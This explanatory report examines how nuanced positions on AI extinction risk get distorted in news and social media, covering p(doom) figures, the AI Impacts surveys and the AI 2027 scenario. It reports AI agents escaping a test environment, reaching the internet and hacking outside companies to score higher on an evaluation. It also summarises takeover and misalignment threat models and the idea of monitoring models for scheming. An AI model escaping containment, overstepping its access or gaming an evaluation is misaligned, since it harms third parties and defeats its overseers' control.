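# Public communication of AI existential risk: why nuanced positions get lost in the news and on social media

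## What people believe about AI extinction risk, and how the public comes to hear it

Public communication of AI existential risk means telling people outside the field how likely artificial intelligence is to end humanity, and how sure anyone can be about that. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of the argument about AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it, whether people could control it, and how much attention the question deserves compared with the harm AI already does. Most researchers attach conditions to their views, but the public often doesn't hear those conditions.

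### Why control might fail, and why it might not

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the case for worry, which starts with how engineers make AI systems. It reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Engineers create a large language model by running an optimisation process over trillions of words, not by writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read off from them what the system will do in a situation it has never met. Training a system to succeed also tends to make it behave as if it wanted to succeed, much as a chess program protects its queen. The danger is that the system may end up with a goal slightly different from the one the engineers had in mind, just as evolution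 favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with a comparably odd goal to have little use for people. They also expect people to lose a fight against it, because it could think thousands of times faster than a brain, copy itself in minutes and find strategies no human would anticipate.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the "godfather of AI", makes a shorter argument that AI could cause human extinction. In remarks reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he argues that an AI pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals, and that some of these could give it a reason to get rid of people, even if no malicious human is involved.

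Doubters dispute each step of this argument. Kraus, who takes the danger seriously but doubts that it is certain, points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the result and change it. Doubters also argue that intelligence is not the same as power: companies could guard their models better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could watch expensive ones for signs of scheming. Weaker AI might even help solve the alignment problem (how to get an AI's goals to match what people intend) before stronger AI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to do that would already be too dangerous to trust. Much of the disagreement depends on whether there is a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one too powerful to stop. If there is, lessons from the weaker systems may not carry over. Kraus finds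 that Yudkowsky and Soares's book never makes clear why they expect such a sharp break.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea. They also argue that organisations give a machine consequential work only after it has proved reliable at smaller jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything.

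An incident from July 2026 is a little awkward for both sides of that argument. OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A very capable system pursued a goal too literally, which is the sort of behaviour Narayanan and Kapoor expected earlier tests to weed out. But it happened during a test, and OpenAI paused its model training afterwards, which is roughly the reaction they would predict.

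### From near-certain extinction to "normal technology"

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the bleakest of the well-known views. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They don't say when, and they weren't worried about any system that existed when they wrote, but they are very confident in the claim itself. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The claim is still conditional on someone building a superintelligence, which is why they propose an international treaty to shut down the relevant research. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* accepts most of the argument but adds a word to the title, making it "everyone (probably) dies". That weakens the prediction from certain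 to more likely than not, though the reviewer still thinks building a superintelligence would be highly unwise.

In October 2026, Hinton told the *Guardian* that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity over the coming decades. People in the field call this kind of estimate p(doom). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number rested on neither science nor research. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Hinton's answer to Huang. Hinton said that he was not making a prediction but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, since nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

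Hinton doesn't claim much precision for the figure either. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and added that nobody knows how to make a proper one, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). But he now thinks the danger is closer: he used to put it 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The same 10% is far more alarming over ten years than over fifty. Sources also disagree about the figure's history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, links the 10 to 20% estimate to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, whereas 凤凰网 reports that he estimated about 10% that year and a higher figure a year later.

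Many people who work on AI safety think the risk is serious but manageable, given time and effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls one such group incrementalists and contrasts them with MIRI. The incrementalists favour a moderate, cautious tone that keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful messaging and would respond to a clear alarm. Both sides believe what they say and also think their own tone is better publicity.

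Narayanan and Kapoor's view is far from all of these, but it has at least as many conditions. Their term "normal" covers electricity and the internet, so it does not mean minor. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, give no probabilities, and expect the large economic effects to take decades. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intent, the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. By that definition, an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting Earth was a speculative risk in early 2025, but nuclear war is not one. Reading "speculative" as "far-fetched" is therefore a mistake, although they also think that the usual stories of AI catastrophe rest on dubious assumptions. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for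 us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses. One is that advanced AI will spread slowly. Another is that people can identify a class of speculative risks and give it low priority.

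Other writers would rather focus on AI's social harms than on extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims that often lacked support, with little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They describe critics who want funding and regulators' time to go to existing problems, such as monopoly, dependence on privately owned systems and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Narayanan and Kapoor also rank social harms of this kind above catastrophe, but their ranking is again conditional, since it assumes that AI is normal technology.

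People who want the focus on the companies can disagree about extinction. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, argues that AI threatens to cause many catastrophic harms, whether or not extinction is one of them, and that private firms should not have such power over the future. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball treats the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

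Nearly all of these views depend on qualifiers, which are words whose removal would change what the speaker is claiming. A qualifier may be a probability, a condition, a time horizon, a defined outcome or a stated degree of confidence. In this report, a nuanced position is a view whose meaning depends on its qualifiers, whether or not the view is moderate. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a nuanced position in this sense, because removing "with current techniques" would change their claim. A flat assurance that AI is harmless is not nuanced, even when delivered calmly, because it has no qualifiers.

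### How the question became public

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of others, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They asked, in mild terms, for research to make AI robust and beneficial while avoiding its "pitfalls".

The institute's next famous letter, in March 2023, was much sharper. Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Even careful academics can lose such details. In a peer-reviewed journal, Bareis and colleagues summarise the demand as a six-month pause to the training of AI systems, a small slip that leaves out the GPT-4 threshold.

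Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and hundreds of others signed it. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, which is presumably why so many people could agree on it. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The publisher's blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books later described the signatories as warning of a "serious risk" of human extinction. The word "serious" was not in the statement they signed, though many of them would no doubt accept it.

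That book came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. Its six-word title summarizes its thesis but leaves out the condition about current techniques.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, staff of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They also wrote that no company or country wants to slow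 down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not jointly ask anyone to slow down now.

### From speaker to audience, and back

Most people hear claims about AI extinction risk indirectly. Someone states a view in a paper, an interview or a post, and other people retell it, usually at a fraction of the length. An editor chooses the part that makes a story and writes a headline for it. On social media, ranking software orders posts by how likely each user is to react to them. The audience then interprets the claim to fit what it already believes, and the speaker, seeing the reaction, words the next statement differently. Any of these steps can remove qualifiers, which can make a claim more frightening or easier to dismiss.

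Some coverage of the July statement made it sound more alarming than it was. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, opens with staff urging the US government to slow the pace of AI development, and quotes the line about the option to buy time only further down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, includes the condition in the opening, which says that the staff want help building the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote in a personal comment beside the statement that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The CNN story's headline describes signatories like Gao fairly well, but it misdescribes the text that all of them signed.

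Narayanan and Kapoor have had the opposite trouble. Narayanan complained in the keynote that people hear "normal" and assume they know the rest, when the essay compares AI to the industrial revolution and not to a hammer or a toothbrush. The two concede on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title. They chose "normal" to signal an obvious alternative to the superintelligence worldview, which a plainer title would not have done. They gave up nuance in their own title, without any journalist's involvement, much as Yudkowsky and Soares did in theirs.

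Speakers who have seen this happen adapt in different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a guide explaining what they had meant. Yudkowsky became blunter, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that somebody has to say what is happening and see how the world responds. Hinton chooses his subjects with his audience in mind. Asked about moral concern for AI systems, he told the *Guardian* that anyone who starts talking about duties to these alien beings will lose the audience, and that he would rather be selfish and side with humans.

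## Why a single probability of doom is easily misread

Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something given what that person knows. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by seeing whether it rained on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to do the checking. A person's estimates should still be consistent with each other. For example, someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction this century can't consistently give 10% to extinction from all causes over the same period.

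The term p(doom) goes back at least to 2010, when a commenter on the forum LessWrong used it to mock organisations that raised money by warning of doom. It spread widely after the release of ChatGPT, mostly among people who used it seriously.

### What the number leaves out

A stated p(doom) usually leaves open what counts as doom, by when, on what condition, and what governments and companies do in the meantime. Take a researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040. If someone does, she gives it a 30% chance of escaping human control, and if it escapes, a 50% chance that humanity dies out. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each step follows quickly or not at all. She can then truthfully report any of these figures:

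| Her p(doom) | What it covers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Extinction by 2040 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 |
| 15% | Extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.3 × 0.5 |
| 18% | Loss of control by 2040 | 0.6 × 0.3 |
| 30% | Loss of control, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.3 |

A researcher can give two probabilities of doom, one more than three times the other, without changing her mind. If she says 30% and a colleague with identical beliefs says 9%, she will sound like a pessimist and the colleague like an optimist.

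Suppose she also thinks that an international treaty would cut the chance of anyone building superintelligence by 2040 from 60% to 20%. With the treaty, her 9% would fall to 3%. Her answer therefore depends on how she expects governments to behave, and listeners can't tell that from the number. A low p(doom) is especially easy to misread, because some people give one on the assumption that humanity will notice the danger and slow down, while a listener may take it as a reason not to slow down.

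Published estimates have this problem too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several famous people's estimates close together: 10 to 20% from Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, 25% from Dario Amodei, and over 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. These figures don't all refer to the same outcome or period, though listing them together makes them look comparable. Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which might fall well short of extinction, while Hubinger meant extinction within ten years. The article gives no timeframe for Hinton's figure, but *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports it as a chance of extinction within three decades. On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity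 in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings of p(doom), including the probability of death within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, and soon after someone builds superintelligence. A commenter under the post invents an exchange between Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take power away from humanity for good but doubt that it would kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction and says 5%, adding that the gamble is worth taking. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

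Even for the same event, one person can sincerely give two different probabilities. Hinton has said that his own reading of the arguments puts the risk above 50%, but that he usually gives 10 to 20% because he also takes into account the people he knows who think it is lower. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, introduces his remarks as personal estimates. Anyone who averages many experts' estimates that are adjusted for other people's views will count the same opinions several times.

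### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17% (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

For the outcome question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

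AI Impacts also put questions about extinction itself to randomly selected subgroups. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of the species. The version about control kept the same outcome but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 repeat of the survey with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, 15% of those contacted, which added a version with a 100-year limit.

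| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: "extremely bad" | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |
| General: extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| Control: the same, through inability to control AI | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | – | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, while a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome 0%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) charts every respondent's answer to the outcome question, and this chart is a much better guide to opinion in the field than any single figure.

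The table also shows higher answers to the control question than to the general one. Those answers should be lower, because every catastrophe that fits the control question also fits the general one. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise, or that people find a specific story more believable than a vague one. The gap appeared again in 2023 with several times as many respondents, which makes noise a less plausible explanation.

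On the control question in 2022, 81 of the 162 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In a talk called "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. This claim left out disempowerment, which the question also covered, and applied the survey respondents' answers to AI researchers in general. Harris and Raskin compared the risk to boarding a plane when half its engineers give it a 10% chance of going down.

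Other people shortened the claim further or embellished it:

- Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, quotes Max Tegmark in *Time*, who left out the inability to control AI, and Yuval Noah Harari in the *New York Times*, who spoke of "over 700 top academics".
- In Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023), the respondents became researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to".
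- BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* dropped the 10% from its headline and had half the field believing that AI "could" cause extinction. Oddly enough, that is an understatement, since three quarters of respondents gave the worst outcome more than 0%.

Lester Holt of NBC described the survey more accurately in an interview transcribed in *Video Link*, telling viewers that nearly half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fairly describes the outcome question, on which 48% gave at least 10%, but it omits the assumption that the machines get built. Raskin then brought up the plane analogy.

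The 2023 survey was also misread. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer of a very divided group as a joint finding. It also described AI becoming "uncontrollable", although the median answer to the question about control was 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. The median answer to that question was 5%, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

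The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the "half of AI researchers" claim in 2023 and was unconvinced. She objected to generalising from so few answers to the whole field. Sundin put the response rate at 4% by dividing the 162 answers by all 4,271 people contacted. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls the claim false.

The 4% charge is a mistake, because Sundin's arithmetic treats people who never saw the control question as if they had refused to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, explains that the survey software showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Mitchell's worry about the sample size is sounder, because with 162 answers, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points either way.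 But in 2023 the control question went to four times as many people, and 51.4% of them gave at least 10%. The claim in the talk holds up rather well if its missing words are restored and "researchers" is changed to "respondents". On the outcome question, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but that drop does not seem to have become a slogan.

It is harder to tell whether the 15% who replied resemble the 85% who didn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face points to leading AI ethics venues and guesses that junior people and those keen to make their voices heard are more likely to respond. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone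 else. This is good evidence that worried activists didn't dominate the responses, though subtler bias is still possible.

Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead. It is also unclear how firmly respondents hold these views. AI Impacts asked them only for "current best guesses". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the public calm of machine learning researchers "wildly out of step" with the idea that half of them see a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter replies that the survey answers may not be all-things-considered beliefs.

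AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but a year later Grace's FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the same general question to people at a Harvard talk on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. But the attendees had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title and had been asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress had passed since the researchers answered. The attendees also had to pick from seven ranges, five of which were above 20%. Kestin and Soares discuss most of these differences, and a headline comparing 50% with 5% would be misleading without them.

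### What people hear in a percentage

People can misunderstand even a precisely stated probability. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in New York and four European cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The standard meaning is that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like these. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. Europeans tended to think that it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area. Gigerenzer recommends naming the class of events that the percentage refers to. Weather forecasters can do this easily, but there is no such class for superintelligence, because nobody has built one before.

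People misread election forecasts in a similar way. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw a projected vote share, and that some confused the two. A candidate with a 70% chance of winning may be only a few points ahead, while one with 70% of the vote would win by a landslide.

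Describing a probability in words can also mislead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues have found in several studies that the public tends to interpret such terms as closer to 50% than the panel intends, even when given the definitions. Readers do better when the number appears beside the word. The Harvard survey did pair numbers with words, but it labelled 5 to 20% "unlikely", so someone who thinks a 10% chance of extinction is an emergency had to choose an answer that sounds reassuring.

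People can also struggle to produce the numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. The far lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies in the FAQ that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for people who already think in percentages, but it is less reassuring about members of the public who are new to the question.

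The plane comparison works because people already know what a crash rate is. Axios, which uses a similar comparison with Boeing, notes that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", while outsiders hear a safety alarm. Sundin objects that no such plane exists yet, and that asking today's researchers about superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The comparison is a fair way to ask how much risk people should accept, but it wrongly makes the 10% sound like an engineer's calculation about a finished machine.

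### Whether to use the number at all

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) think the danger is very large. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky complains that the number works like an astrological sign. He wants people to say how likely doom is given a particular course of action. He adds that people with the same number may have completely different pictures of the future, that most people lack the training to give a meaningful figure, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the intuition. He would rather ask someone for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

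Commenters found that question ambiguous too, asking whose policy he meant and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. More modestly, the post itself suggests giving a range and separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. In the worked example above, that separation would at least distinguish the 15% from the 9%.

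King objects to explicit probabilities mainly because they make the case less persuasive. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone weird, so combining them invites listeners to reject both. Opponents can also call the number made up and shift the conversation to the philosophy of probability. King notes that campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war without making percentages central, and recommends telling a general audience plainly that AI is risky. Budescu's results suggest a drawback to that advice, because "risky" may mean anything from one in a thousand to one in two.

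*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way to start a conversation. If an employee of an AI company answers below 1%, the post's author assumes the employee doesn't know the arguments and explains them. If the answer is 80%, the author can go straight to discussing what the employee should do. The author admits to being badly calibrated on such questions, but that hardly matters for starting a conversation. Large gaps between answers are informative even when the definitions are loose. When Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and agreeing on a definition of "doom" would be unlikely to close a gap that large. The defence is much weaker for a number in a headline, because readers can't ask the person who gave it what they meant.

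In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. But there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no accepted theory for predicting it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, since it can't show whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on these figures, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

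Grace replies that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that lets AI companies carry on is also acting on a guess about the size of the risk, and it may as well hear what thousands of researchers think. The survey also refutes the old reassurance that nobody working in AI is worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also acknowledges that no objective probability is available, but argues that experts' estimates should inform policy anyway.

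The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Grace also says that people should treat the survey figures as rough estimates and investigate further before acting on the exact numbers. A median of 5% is a decent reason to look into the danger, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a treaty and a safety test. That choice depends on how much each would lower the risk, which the surveys didn't cover.

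## How conditional claims and scenarios get reported as predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, everyone will die. This would be refuted only if someone built one that way and people survived. If nobody builds one, the warning remains untested, however many years go by. But someone who heard only "everyone dies" may see that people are still alive in 2040 and conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong.

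Adding probabilities does little to change this. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam has a 60% chance of bursting this winter if the town leaves it alone, and a 5% chance if the town repairs it. She thinks there is only a 20% chance that the town will pay for repairs, so her overall chance of a burst is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. Then she warns the town, and the chance of repairs rises to 70%. The overall chance of a burst falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%. Her warning has more than halved the danger, although her estimates for the repaired and unrepaired dam are the same as before. But if the local paper printed "60% chance that dam will burst", she will probably look like a scaremonger by spring. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that defeats itself in this way a "suicidal prophecy".

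Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses. When a prediction fails, a forecaster can say that people heeded the warning, and nobody can check what would have happened if they hadn't. The excuse is more believable if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as meeting the condition.

### An epidemic and a climate target

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report estimating that the new coronavirus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and nobody spontaneously changed their behaviour. They called this case unlikely. They estimated that isolating the sick and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths, and that a much stricter policy of closures and distancing would cut them much further.

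Britain locked down a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the new measures, deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators took this to mean that he had cut his forecast from half a million, and he had to explain publicly that he hadn't. The earlier figure of 510,000 assumed that the country did nothing.

More than 200,000 people in the UK and over a million in the US eventually died of Covid despite lockdowns and vaccines, so the estimate of 510,000 deaths for a Britain that took no precautions is hard to dismiss as absurd. The low estimate deserves criticism, because its condition was more or less met and Britain still passed 20,000 deaths before the end of April.

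Something similar happened with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's October 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel found that if warming is to stay within 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Since 2030 was twelve years off, the *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and campaigners were soon talking about 12 years to save the world. But 2030 was a milestone towards a chosen target, and the panel had not found that catastrophe would arrive that year or that action after it would be pointless.

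Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, warned that the countdown could backfire. When the date passes without catastrophe, some people will decide that the scientists raised a false alarm, while others may decide that it is too late to act. Keeping the word "if" doesn't prevent this. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She kept a condition, but the consequence had changed from a missed temperature target to the end of the world. She later said that she hadn't meant it literally.

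### What the authors of *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do AI research and improve themselves into a superintelligence during 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite warning signs, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and humanity survives.

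*AI 2027* partly invited people to read its scenario as a prediction. It called the scenario a "best guess" and gave "predictive accuracy" as its goal, though it also described the scenario as "one of many possible futures". In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team chose what seemed most likely on the main points and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with. He also thinks it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, and remembers many of his co-authors being close to 50%. The team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

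The year in the title of AI 2027 caused more trouble than the plot. For the authors, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental tasks). Many people took it for the median, the date by which the authors saw a 50% chance of AGI. The two can be quite far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving before 2027, 18% to 2027 itself, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

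AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Lifland and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (work on first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

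The title *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when he and Lifland began writing, but neither man's by the time they published. At the launch, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thinks things will move this fast, and answered "sort of no". They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and also "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. But most people who heard of *AI 2027* never read his blog post, and the scenario's front page had no note about modes and medians until November 2025, more than seven months after the launch.

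### How the press reported the delay

That same month, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 even at publication, and that they were now "a bit longer still". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included this post, along with the reply "bro what" from an OpenAI employee known as Roon. The reaction is natural, because someone who names a scenario after a year and then says the year was never the central estimate sounds evasive, even when it's true.

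*The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, treats the later date as the collapse of a prediction. Marcus had argued in the spring that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the story described, and the story's authors agree. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, but the scenario was not a schedule that could be postponed. Marcus also announces that Kokotajlo "is now with me" in thinking that AGI probably won't come this decade, which makes a near-even probability sound like a change of sides. He adds a flat prediction of his own, which has two years left to run, that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term.

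A wave of news stories followed around January 2026, after the group published a new forecasting model. The *Guardian*'s headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", kept the qualifier "possible". *Inc.* wrote that an "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's worst ending. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* made the same mistake in 2025, although as a question. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", although nobody at the AI Futures Project had claimed to know that.

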